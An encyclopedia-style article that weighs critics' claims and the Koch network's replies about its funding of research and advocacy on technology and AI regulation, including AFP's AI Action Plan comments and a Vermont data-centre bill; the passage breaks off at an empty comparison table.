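# Critiques of Charles Koch Foundation influence on technology and AI policy

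## The Charles Koch Foundation and the organisations around it

The Charles Koch Foundation is an American foundation that mainly funds universities and scholars. Its founder, Charles Koch, took charge of his family's industrial company in Wichita, Kansas, in 1967 and became one of the richest people in the United States. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Money and Democracy*, he and his late brother David gave hundreds of millions of dollars to philanthropy, much of it for the study of free markets. Watchdog groups, journalists and some academics argue that money from the foundation and its sister organisations supports research and advocacy against regulating technology companies and artificial intelligence (AI). The foundation and its grantees respond that scholars choose their own questions and reach their own conclusions, and that any shared positions come from a belief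 in limited government and free expression.

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from the phrase "Koch money", which can mean a university grant from the foundation, a think-tank grant from a separate charity, an advertising campaign by a political group, or lobbying by the company. Different bodies do these things under different legal rules. Most of the documented activity on AI is by bodies other than the foundation.

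### The bodies and how they fit together

Stand Together is the umbrella name for the Koch network, the foundations, advocacy groups and donors organised around Charles Koch. Elliott's TIME profile of father and son, *Charles Koch & Chase Koch* (2026), called it their "marquee effort". It was called the Seminar Network until May 2019. According to AllSides' *The Koch network is reorganizing under a new name* (2019), the network at the time included the groups funded by Koch and about 700 other donors, who each gave at least $100,000 a year. InfluenceWatch, a reference site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, describes both the Charles Koch Foundation and Americans for Prosperity as part of Stand Together.

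Americans for Prosperity (AFP), the network's political advocacy group, campaigns, advertises and lobbies. It has a charitable counterpart, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. Koch, Inc., formerly Koch Industries, is the family company, with businesses in oil, gas, chemicals and data centres. An editor's correction to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Stand Together's Call for Philanthropic Pluralism Rings Hollow* describes the company as separate from Stand Together. This is legally correct, though both are tied to the same family.

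Stand Together Trust makes grants to what it calls "social entrepreneurs" in education, communities, business and government, and funds a good deal of policy research. On a conference page, it describes itself as "formerly the Charles Koch Institute", but it took over only the institute's grant-making. Its staff announced that the grant-making had taken the new name on 1 January and that the institute's educational programmes would go to Stand Together Fellowships. Exposed by CMD, the news site of the watchdog Center for Media and Democracy, used paperwork to trace the reorganisation, which took effect in 2022. The institute's legal entity became Stand Together Fellowships, while its policy grants moved to an existing charity, The Seminar Network, Inc., which now operates as Stand Together Trust.

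In its published answers to common questions, the Charles Koch Foundation describes the Stand Together community as "a group of independent organizations". Tax filings suggest closer ties, at least among the grant-makers. All seven directors and officers whom ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust* lists for the trust in 2024 also served as directors or officers of the foundation that year, and the two bodies share a suite in Arlington, Virginia. On its own return, Stand Together Trust (2025) lists the foundation as a related organisation directly controlled by "STFEL", evidently Stand Together Fellowships, which was formerly the Charles Koch Institute.

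That return does not list AFP or Koch, Inc. as related organisations. AFP is connected to the network through shared backers and aims, and through transfers such as the $745,504 that Stand Together Trust gave AFP's sister charity in 2024.

### What tax law permits

The Charles Koch Foundation (2025) reports in its latest return, for 2024, that it is a private foundation under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. This is the most restricted legal form in the network. A private foundation may pay for research on any policy question, including research that supports or opposes a particular bill, provided the work sets out the facts fully enough for readers to form their own view. If the foundation spends money trying to influence legislation, it generally owes an excise tax that starts at 20 per cent of the amount spent. It may still give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as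 long as it does not earmark the gift for lobbying.

Stand Together Trust is also a 501(c)(3) charity, but it files the ordinary Form 990, which private foundations may not use. Such a charity may lobby, as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its work. If it chooses to follow a fixed spending schedule instead, it can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying. Stand Together Trust reports that its award letters forbid grantees to use the money for lobbying or political purposes. This restriction still allows grantees to lobby with money from other sources.

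AFP is a 501(c)(4) organisation, the usual form for an advocacy group. It may lobby without limit on the issues it exists to promote, and it may take part in elections as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable tax deduction.

For tax purposes, "lobbying" means trying to influence legislation. It doesn't include public comments, which are written submissions to a government agency on a proposed rule or plan. A university centre or think tank can therefore file any number of comments on AI rules without using up its lobbying allowance, and a foundation can pay for the underlying research without owing tax.

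### What each body must disclose

Private foundations must file the IRS's *Form 990-PF* (2025), an annual return that is open to public inspection. It requires them to name their donors and list every grant with its recipient, amount and stated purpose. Because donors are named, KochDocs' *2018 Charles Koch Foundation IRS Form 990* (2020), a page in an online archive about the network, could show that Charles Koch personally gave the foundation $50 million in 2018 and that two family trusts added about $78 million.

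Ordinary charities and advocacy groups must disclose their larger grants and related organisations, but they may withhold donors' names from the public. Koch, Inc., as a privately held company, publishes no comparable accounts. Both Koch, Inc. and AFP must report their federal lobbying in separate filings to Congress.

The difference matters more now because, whatever the motive, the larger share of the giving has shifted to Stand Together Trust, which does not have to identify its donors to the public. The foundation's total expenses fell from $147 million in 2018 to about $68 million in 2024. Over roughly the same period, by ProPublica's figures, Stand Together Trust's annual expenses rose from $46 million in 2019 to $159 million. In 2024 the foundation received only $44,958 in new contributions, all from a single Koch trust, and otherwise relied on its assets of $759 million, while Stand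 Together Trust received $153 million.

Some of Stand Together Trust's funding can still be traced, because it has to report transfers from related organisations. In 2024 these included $63 million from the Charles Koch Charitable Fund and $50 million from the Stand Together Foundation, together roughly three-quarters of its contributions. The charitable fund must name its own donors because it is a private foundation, but the Stand Together Foundation does not have to, because it is a public charity.

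### The foundation's technology grants

The Charles Koch Foundation paid out $64.1 million in grants in 2024. More than a third, $23.7 million, went to the foundation that receives gifts for George Mason University in Virginia. The university is home to the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre that works on technology policy among other subjects. The Koch foundation's 2024 grant list does not name Mercatus, and the foundation did not report how the George Mason money was divided among the university's centres, so it is unclear how much went to Mercatus or to technology research. Stand Together Trust paid Mercatus $71,730 directly that year.

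For grants with an explicit technology purpose, the foundation's announcements are more useful than its tax returns, although they usually omit the amount. The earliest clear case dates from 2 October 2017. The Charles Koch Foundation's *A commitment to digital free speech* (2017) announced its sponsorship of free-speech reporting by Techdirt, a technology news site then facing a $15 million lawsuit from a man who says he invented email. Other funders also contributed, and the foundation gave no figure for its share.

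In the same announcement, the foundation wrote that policymakers must avoid undermining protections such as Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. This is slightly at odds with its published answer of "No" to the question of whether it lobbies, engages in advocacy or supports candidates. The statement is mild advocacy in the ordinary sense, though it is not lobbying in the tax sense.

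The announcement also included a promise of support from the Charles Koch Institute, the foundation's sister body, for a one-day symposium, The Future of Speech Online. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital civil-liberties group, hosted the event, working with the Newseum Institute. Because the money was the Charles Koch Institute's, lists of "Koch Foundation" technology grants should not include it.

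In April 2018 the Charles Koch Foundation (2018) said it had committed funding to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which studies and litigates free-speech questions, for scholars' work on the legal implications of rapid advances in technology. It gave no sum there either, and its 2024 return lists no grant to Columbia. A joint project on technology's role in civic discourse prompted the statement. The project's other backers included the Hewlett Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Facebook. Several of those funders have politics very different from Koch's, which makes it harder to read the project as part of a campaign against regulation. Facebook, however, had a direct stake in the project's conclusions.

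Several university programmes followed. The Charles Koch Foundation's *Major Grant Agreements* is an index of its multi-year contracts with universities, and does not list amounts. The 2019 entries include a New York University centre on how information flows online, a University of Florida initiative on digital markets, and an agreement with George Mason's school of policy and government described only as a research grant. The 2020 entries include a University of Nebraska centre on law and technology. In the Charles Koch Foundation's *Free Speech & Peace News*, an entry for 9 September 2020 announces a Stanford programme on the implications of making companies responsible for users' speech, the same Section 230 question as in the Techdirt post three years earlier.

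These grants are concentrated on online speech and platform liability, subjects on which the foundation has a stated view. A list of grants does not show what the scholars went on to conclude.

### Grants on AI

Very few foundation grants on AI can be documented. No entry in the index of major agreements mentions AI. The 2024 return lists the purpose of every grant as "general operating support", whether the recipient is George Mason, a workforce charity or a restaurant association's educational arm. This cannot be a full description, because the foundation tells applicants in the same return to state the specific project they want money for. Some of these grants may well pay for work on AI, but there is no way to tell from the filing which ones do.

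The foundation grants most likely to be connected to AI went to recipients in Logan, Utah. The foundation gave $500,000 in 2024 to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University with a technology programme, and another $2.5 million to the university. Stand Together Trust's giving is easier to connect to AI because it supports organisations whose main work is technology policy.

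| Recipient, 2024 | Charles Koch Foundation | Stand Together Trust |
|---|---:|---:|
| George Mason University Foundation | $23,675,637 | $92,463 |
| Mercatus Center | none listed | $71,730 |
| Utah State University | $2,500,000 | none listed |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | $500,000 | $395,318 |
| Abundance Institute | none listed | $5,720,600 |
| Stanford University | $332,571 | $500,000 |
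| TechFreedom | none listed | $280,000 |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | none listed | $220,000 |
| R Street Institute | none listed | $215,908 |

The Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies including AI, received the fourth-largest of the grants Stand Together Trust made that year, which totalled $132 million. This grant was also for general operations, so it supported an organisation active on AI policy, but calling all of it AI funding would be an overstatement.

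Stand Together Trust also invested $4.5 million in Trust Ventures AI Fund LP, a partnership in which it held 99.8 per cent. This investment is not a grant, but it means the trust has a financial interest in AI while also funding AI policy groups. The investment is small compared with the trust's $304 million in assets.

### Tracing influence through a career: Neil Chilson

Critics often trace Koch influence through people, and Neil Chilson's career shows what that method can and cannot establish. Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist who joined the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, in 2014 and became its acting chief technologist. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson*, he later worked at the Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together on reducing barriers to innovation. He then became a senior research fellow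 at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, and later head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute. His official witness biography for Congress, *About Neil*, gives the same sequence but omits the Charles Koch Institute.

The first link is employment, since Koch organisations used to pay Chilson to work on technology policy. We can infer something about his views and contacts from that job, but not who pays him now. He also once held a legal position at Public Knowledge, which generally favours stronger rules for technology companies, and few people would attribute his current work to that job.

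The foundation and Stand Together Trust also gave grants to the Center for Growth and Opportunity. But the figures above are for 2024, and neither funder tied them to his post or to the years he held it. Stand Together Trust marked its payment "KAP", the initials of the Koch Associate Program, which trains nonprofit staff, so that money probably had little to do with research. The $2.5 million went to Utah State, the university that hosts the centre, rather than to the centre itself.

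The firmest link is to the Abundance Institute. Stand Together Trust gave the institute $5.7 million in 2024, while the Charles Koch Foundation reported no grant to it that year. By April 2025 Chilson was appearing before Congress as the institute's head of AI policy. He used to work for the Koch network and now works for an institute that Stand Together Trust funds heavily, so calling him a "Koch Foundation-funded AI expert" names the wrong organisation.

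## The critics' case: Koch money and opposition to technology and AI rules

Critics of Koch technology funding often begin with a 1996 essay in *Philanthropy* magazine by Richard Fink, for many years Charles Koch's top adviser. Fink was writing for donors choosing between universities, think tanks and activist groups. *The Structure of Social Change* (Fink, 2012), a later version of the essay, bases its advice on a model of production by the economist Friedrich Hayek.

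In Hayek's model, people can produce more consumer goods if they first save and invest in tools. Fink's example is Robinson Crusoe, who fishes by hand until he has stored enough food to spend time making a net. Fink applied the same reasoning to ideas. In his account, university scholars supply the raw material, abstract theories that often mean little to a layperson. Think tanks turn the theories into proposals for real problems. Activist groups then put the proposals into terms that citizens can act on and build coalitions to press for them. Fink reported the usual complaints about each: academic work can take decades to produce tangible results, think tanks publish more than anyone could read, and activists may compromise too easily. He concluded that the three were complementary and that donors needed all of them.

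KochDocs, the critical online archive, describes this as a three-step process for financing policy ideas. It adds that politicians also receive money, a step Fink left out, and that Koch advocacy groups then press them to adopt the policies. Fink's career supports the view that the Koch organisations worked as parts of one plan. He founded the Mercatus Center with Charles Koch, co-founded the group that became the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, and helped set up AFP. He was also an executive vice president of Koch Industries and president of the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, as the Charles Koch Foundation was then called.

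If the critics are right about the model, a university grant can serve a political purpose even when the donor attaches no conditions, because the donor is also paying the people who will use the research. Evidence that a scholar worked freely would then only partly rebut their criticism. But Fink did not propose telling scholars what to conclude, and he did not discuss technology. Donors with different politics could adopt the same model. To apply it to technology policy, critics have to show that arguments or people moved from one stage to the next.

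### Google, the platforms and antitrust

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog that studies large technology companies, searched tax records, financial disclosures, nonprofit reports and other public records for links between Google and the Koch network. *Google and the Koch Network*, published in December 2019, identified at least 32 policy groups and universities that had received money from both since 2010. At least 22 were conservative or libertarian organisations, including the Heritage Foundation, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Mercatus Center.

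The watchdog also gave examples of collaboration between groups funded by Koch and Google. In August 2017, executives at the Charles Koch Institute and Engine, a technology policy group that Google funds, wrote an opinion piece defending Section 230, the liability shield for platforms. In May 2018, groups with funding from the Charles Koch Foundation and Google held a day-long conference in Washington on the difficulty of moderating online content. Evan Engstrom of Engine called the institute and the foundation "a thoughtful partner".

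The Tech Transparency Project was less sure what the Kochs gained from the relationship. It suggested that they wanted to protect their technology investments and i360, their political data company, which privacy rules might also cover. It thought they might also want a better reputation in Silicon Valley.

AFP's part was more public. In spring 2019, shortly after Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed breaking up Facebook, Google and Amazon, AFP ran two weeks of online advertisements in the home states of all 22 members of the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to CNN Business' *Silicon Valley has a powerful defender in antitrust fight*, the advertisements urged the senators to oppose using antitrust law to break up technology companies. Two trade associations welcomed the campaign, and one of them had all three companies as members. The Koch network denied being part of any coordinated effort.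 In September AFP ran advertisements asking state attorneys general "not to politicize" their antitrust investigations.

These campaigns are good evidence that AFP opposed antitrust action against the companies, because AFP said so in its own advertisements. They are much weaker evidence about the Charles Koch Foundation, which faces far tighter limits on lobbying.

Critics often put the cost of the wider effort at $10 million, but their description of that figure has changed with repetition. CNBC originally reported, as quoted in BuzzFlash's *Koch Industries, Masters of Far Right-Wing Skullduggery, Target Silicon Valley*, that the network had spent at least that much over four years "to combat the backlash against new technologies and encourage digital free speech", citing one unnamed person familiar with the group's funding. Campaign for Accountability's *CfA Releases New Report Revealing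 Google’s Longstanding Ties to Koch Political Network*, the press release for the 2019 study, describes it as more than $10 million spent defending companies such as Google and Facebook from regulatory challenges.

The two descriptions cover different activities. Encouraging digital free speech could include, for example, the foundation's sponsorship of Techdirt's reporting, which did not protect Google from a regulator. The CNBC figure is a rough minimum for the network's spending on technology causes of all kinds. Readers cannot tell from it how much went to opposing regulation or which Koch body paid.

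Exposed by CMD took up the argument in 2023, after bipartisan antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies had stalled in Congress. It quoted Politico's finding that groups opposing the legislation had received more than $1.5 million from the "Koch Foundation" in 2019 alone, and listed AFP, TechFreedom and the American Enterprise Institute among the Koch-funded opponents of the 2021 bills.

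Politico's figure is one of the few the critics cite that cover the foundation's own grants. It is small compared with the foundation's total spending at the time, and the foundation made the grants two years before the 2021 bills. Politico counted money given to groups that opposed the bills, but such groups usually work on other subjects too, so it would be wrong to treat the whole sum as funding for antitrust work.

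The same article reported that Koch foundations had given George Mason University at least $179 million since 2005, and that Google, Amazon and Facebook had together given it more than $2 million over three years. According to Exposed by CMD, papers from Mercatus helped keep the bills from leaving committee in 2021. The papers took a side, but the article doesn't identify any legislator who changed position because of them.

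Exposed by CMD also documented the political money that KochDocs says is missing from Fink's model. Koch Industries' political action committee (PAC) had given $60,000 since 2011 to the campaigns of Jim Jordan, the Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee in 2023. Jordan chose Thomas Massie to lead the antitrust subcommittee, passing over Ken Buck, a Republican who favoured stronger enforcement. The donations came from the company's PAC, not the foundation, and were much smaller than the $300,000 or more that Jordan had received from communications and electronics PACs since 2006. It is therefore hard to attribute the appointment to Koch money in particular.

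### What shared funding can show

When two donors support the same group, it shows that each thought the group worth supporting, but not whether they discussed it or whether either influenced the group's conclusions. The Tech Transparency Project's count of 32 is hard to interpret without knowing how many groups each donor funds in total and how much overlap is normal among large donors. Some organisations on the list, such as the Heritage Foundation, work on many subjects besides technology.

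The joint opinion piece is better evidence than the count because it shows Koch staff and a Google-funded group working together on Section 230, where Google had a great deal at stake. It's reasonable to call this cooperation, but it doesn't establish that money changed anyone's mind, since both sides may already have held the same view.

There is also some evidence that the network had its own views about how technology companies should behave. *The Koch political network has given itself a new job* (Brody, 2020) reported that it was advising companies to be good stewards of people's data and to resist pressure to police political advertisements or give the government access to encrypted devices. This is only weak evidence against the critics, because only the advice on data placed a demand on the companies, while the rest was about resisting outside pressure.

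### AFP and the AI Action Plan

The Tech Transparency Project published its Google study, which concerns online platforms, three years before the release of ChatGPT. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, has since published a study of a university centre and the AI moratorium, the proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The broadest account of Koch organisations' work on AI is *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, an investigation published in December 2025 by the climate news site DeSmog.

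AFP has campaigned for lighter regulation of AI and faster approval of energy projects. DeSmog argues that if these campaigns succeed, demand for Koch, Inc.'s traditional products could rise. The company makes much of its money from oil and gas, and AI data centres need enormous amounts of electricity. Neither AFP nor Koch, Inc. responded to DeSmog's request for comment.

DeSmog's main document on AI is a set of comments that Americans for Prosperity (2025) sent on 14 March 2025 to the federal office gathering views for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Two of the group's analysts, Faith Burns and James Czerniawski, objected to the more than 800 proposals to regulate AI that state legislators had introduced that year. They argued that 50 different sets of rules would raise costs and reduce competition, and asked the White House to lead "a moratorium to establish a learning period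 on AI" so that Congress and federal regulators could understand the technology before writing new rules. They cited as a precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which restricted state taxes on internet access.

AFP also asked for regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules. It opposed restrictions on open-source AI and wanted the government to consider leasing federal land to data centres. It proposed a health care AI programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the federal effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

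The open-source passage is a small example of Fink's model. In it, Burns and Czerniawski relied on a comment that Neil Chilson and a colleague wrote for the Abundance Institute in 2024. AFP thus brought the White House an argument from an institute that Stand Together Trust funds heavily. The estimate AFP cited for the economic value of open-source software came from a Harvard Business School working paper. The link between a Koch-funded think tank and a Koch activist group is therefore documented, but it does not extend back to a university programme that the foundation funded.

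DeSmog's account of energy goes somewhat beyond AFP's comments. Its opening paragraphs join AFP's phrase about seizing the moment for AI to a request to "clear the red tape" for energy companies, which appears a page later in the comments. The AI phrase actually introduces AFP's proposals on sandboxes and Operation Warp Speed. Energy is still a major theme of the comments, with several pages on electricity demand from data centres.

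In these comments, AFP did not ask the administration to favour fossil fuels over renewable energy. Its examples of projects delayed by permitting were nuclear reactors and a natural gas pipeline. It noted that some data centres generate their own power from batteries, fuel cells or renewables.

DeSmog has better evidence from AFP's other campaigns that the group prefers fossil fuels. AFP ran a $20 million campaign for the 2025 tax law, which cut clean-energy tax credits, and Burns promoted the law's oil, gas and coal leasing. In a petition to its members, AFP linked faster permitting to new pipelines and larger exports of crude oil and liquefied natural gas. It is fair to conclude that AFP favours fossil fuels and uses AI's demand for electricity as one argument for building more energy infrastructure. DeSmog's documents do not show whether it does so to benefit Koch, Inc.

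It is also hard to show that AFP influenced the AI Action Plan, which the administration released in July 2025. DeSmog quotes the plan's promise to reject "radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape" in order to build AI infrastructure. AFP had also complained about red tape, but its comments contain nothing like the phrase about climate dogma. The administration was already moving to cut red tape. President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's main AI order on his first day in office, and AFP praised him for it in its comments. When a group asks for policies that a government already favours, the resulting policy will resemble the group's requests whether or not anyone acted on them.

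The case would be more convincing if an unusual proposal had appeared in AFP's comments and then in the plan, but not in earlier administration statements or other groups' submissions. An account from someone who had used AFP's comments in drafting the plan would also help. After the release, the White House posted praise for the plan from AFP, alongside similar statements from Chevron, Meta and IBM. AFP's praise shows that it liked the plan but doesn't establish that it influenced it.

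DeSmog's evidence about Dean Ball relates more directly to the drafting of the plan. Ball was a fellow at Mercatus, which has received millions of dollars from the Charles Koch Foundation, before he became an AI adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to DeSmog, a National Journal webinar described him as "intimately involved in the drafting" of the plan. He later joined the Foundation for American Innovation, whose supporters include Stand Together Trust.

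Ball's career shows that a scholar from a Koch-funded centre contributed to federal AI policy, but not that Mercatus gave him his views. Mercatus and the White House may each have hired him because he already held them. DeSmog also quotes Ball's expectation that the growth of data centres would probably lead to more use of natural gas than would otherwise have occurred, but this forecast is weak evidence that he wanted to help gas producers. Critics of the foundation can still reasonably care that a donor, by paying for research posts, can increase the number of people with a particular outlook who are qualified for government jobs, without asking any of them to change their opinions.

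### Koch, Inc.'s data centres and the Vermont bill

Koch Inc. also has a direct financial interest in AI infrastructure. Its real estate investment arm and the entrepreneur Jakob Carnemark created Edged, a data-centre company. Koch Inc. has said Edged builds large projects for some of the biggest cloud-computing companies, including a 96-megawatt facility in Chicago. In *Koch Rides the Data Center Boom*, an August article for the Center for Media and Democracy, Wiener (2026) counted seven Edged data centres in the United States and six more proposed or in development.

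Wiener described this as a "$15-billion stake in the industry". The number appears to come from a Bloomberg report, cited later in Wiener's article, that Koch was considering bids for Edged that could reach $15 billion or more. That is a possible sale price for the company, and Koch may not have invested that much or owned all of it. Edged has also borrowed heavily, and a bid may take its debts into account. Bacudo's *Edged US secures USD $2 billion for data centre build* (2026) reported nearly $2 billion in new financing that year. Two days after Wiener's article, Democracy Labs' *Charles Koch's seven polluting data centers* (2026) repeated the $15 billion stake without mentioning the bids.

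The interest is large even if the figure is misleading, but it may be temporary. CRE Daily's *AI Surge Fuels Major Data-Center Stake Sales in US*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, listed Edged among the companies that had hired bankers to seek offers in summer 2026. Until Koch sells, however, rules that make data centres more expensive to build could reduce what buyers will pay.

Critics raised this conflict of interest in Vermont, where legislators were considering H.727, a bill to regulate data centres able to use at least 20 megawatts. The bill would have required the centres to generate renewable energy on site and to protect other electricity customers from the costs of serving the centres. It would also have barred on-site fossil-fuel generation except in emergencies.

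In a letter filed on 19 May, Burgin (2026), AFP's deputy regional director, urged the Senate's leader to reject that chamber's version of the bill. She objected that regulators could refuse a project if they did not think it served the "general good of the State", a standard she considered too vague for investors to rely on. She called a proposed climate payment an industry-specific tax and warned that companies would build elsewhere.

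The Vermont Public Interest Research Group (VPIRG), which campaigned for the bill, accused AFP of acting out of self-interest. VPIRG's *Why is the Koch’s Dark Money Group Trying to Kill Vermont’s Data center bill?* cited Koch's data-centre company, its venture investments in AI and AFP's funding from fossil-fuel interests. The group also objected that Burgin claimed to write on behalf of "hardworking Vermonters" when AFP had no staff in the state. VPIRG made these charges against AFP and Koch, Inc., and none against the Charles Koch Foundation.

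Burgin did not mention Koch's data-centre business in her letter, and legislators could reasonably have wanted to know about it. But none of the Edged sites that Wiener listed was in Vermont, so any commercial benefit would have come mainly from discouraging similar laws elsewhere, as VPIRG suggested. AFP also opposes mandates and permitting rules in many other industries, so it might well have opposed H.727 even if Koch had owned no data centres.

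AFP got the outcome it wanted. The Senate had passed the bill by 26 votes to 3, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it on 28 May. The next day the House voted 83 to 52 in favor of overriding the veto, seven votes short of the required two-thirds. In the veto letter, reproduced in Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727*, Scott argued that existing state law was strong enough and that the bill could drive jobs and investment to other states.

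Scott's point about investment resembles Burgin's, but his administration had made it before she filed her letter. On 8 May, Poor (2026), the planning director at Vermont's Department of Public Service, told a Senate committee that the department would oppose the bill because of the new climate payment, which would raise about $6 million a year. Poor warned that the payment would signal to new industries to look elsewhere. He offered to replace it with a requirement that data centres bring their own non-emitting power.

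Some environmental campaigners also supported the veto. Despathy (2026) wrote *Extraction of cash, extortion, and pollution killed the data center bill* as an officer of Vermonters for a Clean Environment, which had helped develop the bill. She blamed the Senate for adding the payment and for language she believed would allow water pollution. Americans for Prosperity applauded Scott's decision but did not claim to have caused it.

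## The reply: independent scholars, open debate and limited government

Neither AFP nor Koch, Inc. answered DeSmog's questions about AI, so the network's defence comes mostly from older statements. Most of these are from the Charles Koch Foundation and concern its university grants, while a few are from Stand Together staff and concern technology companies. These statements hardly mention AI, but the same arguments would apply to AI research and advocacy.

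### Scholars choose their own questions

Ryan Stowers, the foundation's executive director, made its main argument in a letter to USA Today in September 2020. The Charles Koch Foundation's *Ryan Stowers discusses academic freedom in USA Today* (2020) quotes him as writing that the foundation had supported more than 400 universities in ten years, and that universities and "scholars decide what and how to conduct their research". The number is some evidence of independence, since few donors could supervise work on 400 campuses. But the money is concentrated, with more than a third of it going to George Mason University's foundation in 2024.

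The Charles Koch Foundation summarises its giving principles as "Faculty call the shots". Under these principles, scholars develop the proposals, and each university follows its normal procedures for hiring, curriculum and peer review. The foundation's *Grant Agreement* (2021), an annotated template, turns the principles into contract terms. A university that signs it can cite those terms if the foundation later tries to interfere.

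Some grantees say the foundation leaves them independent. Techdirt announced its 2017 sponsorship in *Now With More Free Speech Reporting*, which named the Charles Koch Foundation among the sponsors and said Techdirt kept "full editorial control over all content". Jameel Jaffer, director of the Knight Institute at Columbia, wrote that the institute's new funders wanted it to develop its own positions and choose its own projects. The foundation had pledged $3.25 million over five years to the institute's endowment. An endowment gift is better evidence of independence than a promise, because a donor has little control over the money once it is in the endowment. However, the foundation says it doesn't typically fund endowments.

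The think tanks most involved in AI policy have said less in response. The Abundance Institute does not appear to have replied publicly to criticism of its Koch funding. DeSmog's article, which describes Dean Ball's time at Mercatus, includes no comment from the centre and does not indicate whether DeSmog asked for one.

The foundation also points to its openness, saying it was the first in the United States to post its major multi-year agreements with universities and that it plans to continue. As of November 2025, its index listed 35 agreements. Thirty-one dated from 2018 to 2020, and only one, with Dartmouth College in 2022, was more recent. The index does not show whether the foundation signed fewer long contracts as the network's giving moved to Stand Together Trust or stopped posting some of them. It has no entry for the Knight Institute pledge, perhaps because the foundation does not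 count the institute as a university. The posting commitment also does not cover Stand Together Trust's grants to think tanks, which matter more for AI.

The critics' best answer is that a donor can influence research without directing it, by funding scholars who already share its views. *From Direct to Diffuse Donor Influence*, published by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), examined 72 agreements between the foundation and academic institutions, signed from 1990 to 2024. It found that contracts signed through 2013 gave donors considerable direct control over hiring. Later contracts dropped that control but often paid for a centre run by a named individual, which still gave the donor considerable influence over work on campus.

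The template shows how this could work. The contract names the centre's director, whom the university has selected, and a lead faculty member must approve everyone who joins. The university submits a new request for money each year, which the foundation may decline. The foundation may also end the agreement on 30 days' notice if the programmes "are not advancing the Center's Mission". In its notes on the template, the foundation says the power to approve colleagues helps faculty get the talent they need, and that many funders, including government agencies, make awards annually. Both explanations are plausible, but a director who hopes for another year's money still has a reason to keep the donor happy.

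The Charles Koch Foundation is fairly open about choosing whom to support. It says it learns about scholars' past research before forming partnerships with them. According to its *Who We Support*, it declines requests that fall outside its vision. This can create a selection effect, in which funder and scholar agree because the funder chose someone who already held the view. Even if Stowers is right about every grantee, the foundation would still influence which research gets done. Every funder makes such choices, though, so this criticism is about the balance of research on a subject and gives no reason to doubt a particular scholar's honesty.

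### Intimidation and scrutiny

The foundation also argues that attacks on its grants discourage scholars from working on unpopular ideas. John Hardin, its director of university relations, made this case in May 2018, after old gift agreements with George Mason University became public. In *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants*, Hardin (2018) welcomed questions about the foundation's philanthropy but accused some activists of "attempting to silence ideas and research that they find disagreeable". He called this a tactic to intimidate professors.

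A junior economist who sees colleagues get bad press over a grant may turn down similar money or avoid the subject, even if the research would have been sound. But Hardin named no professor who had done either.

The foundation has made similar complaints about the political right. In March 2020 the conservative group Turning Point USA asked its members to secretly record professors they disagreed with. In a statement from the Charles Koch Foundation (2020), its vice president Charlie Ruger responded that inciting harassment against scholars is "always wrong". Two years earlier its director of free expression, Sarah Ruger, had called efforts to put progressive professors on watch lists "truly McCarthyism 2.0", in remarks the foundation republished. The foundation also objected to an Arizona proposal to mandate speakers' viewpoints at universities, and to "divisive concepts" policies, which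 restrict teaching about race and sex.

This record suggests that the foundation's concern for academic freedom is sincere, but it doesn't show that scrutiny of donors is a form of intimidation. Secretly recording a class is very different from asking who paid for a research centre, and the foundation has sometimes blurred the two. The political group American Bridge requested emails between Mississippi State University faculty and the foundation, which had given $365,000 for a new institute there. In an earlier opinion piece, quoted by Election Law Blog, the foundation called the request an "overtly political fishing expedition". Requesting professors' emails is more intrusive than requesting a contract, but emails may be the only record of what a donor asked for informally.

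Critics can reply that many of the people asking for scrutiny are themselves professors. The AAUP says that its George Mason chapter, the faculty senate and a student-led organisation pushed the university into reviewing its gift agreements and adopting a new policy. The association considers donor power over appointments and programmes a violation of academic freedom, so it sees transparent funding rules as a protection for scholars.

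Hardin's complaint is stronger against critics who want to exclude the foundation altogether. UnKoch My Campus' *Model Funding Policies for Higher Ed* offers universities rules to guard against interference from all private donors, but it also includes a template for "disaffiliation" from the Charles Koch Foundation. At Wake Forest University, 189 faculty members signed a petition about a Koch-funded institute. According to the student newspaper Old Gold & Black, the faculty senate then voted in March 2017 to ask the administration to stop taking the foundation's money for any institute or centre. A ban could end the project of a scholar who had done nothing wrong, while a disclosure rule would still let that scholar accept a grant. But the Wake Forest senators' committee argued that the network's grants were meant to turn scholarship into "raw material" for think tanks, which publishing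 the contracts would not prevent.

Critics also doubt that the Kochs apply the principle to themselves. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the Koch brothers hired a private firm as part of a counterattack on Jane Mayer, a New Yorker writer who had investigated them. The brothers' conduct is not a reason to dismiss the foundation's own statements.

### Principle or service to industry

The network says that it opposes regulation on principle, whether or not technology companies benefit. Politico's *'Populist mobs' vs. the Kochs* quotes Jesse Blumenthal, who led technology policy at Stand Together, responding to questions about AFP's 2019 antitrust advertisements: "Our role is not to defend these companies". He said the network's role was to criticise a potentially illegitimate use of government power, and that any company that had broken antitrust law should face investigation. AFP's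 targets that year included two allies, the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, whom the Koch organisation had supported in the previous year's elections.

Stand Together published technology principles in January 2020. Among other things, it told companies to post clear data-use policies, resist warrantless surveillance and stop seeking special deals from government. It also told them not to use regulation or antitrust enforcement against competitors. Blumenthal gave Brody two examples: Yelp's complaints about Google, and Google's support for the 2015 net neutrality rules, which regulated broadband providers. "That's just corporate welfare," he said. He told The Washington Times (2020) that the agenda was "industry and business model agnostic".

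One way to test this claim is to ask who gains from each position.

| Position | Koch body | Large technology firms | Koch, Inc. |
|---|---|---|---|
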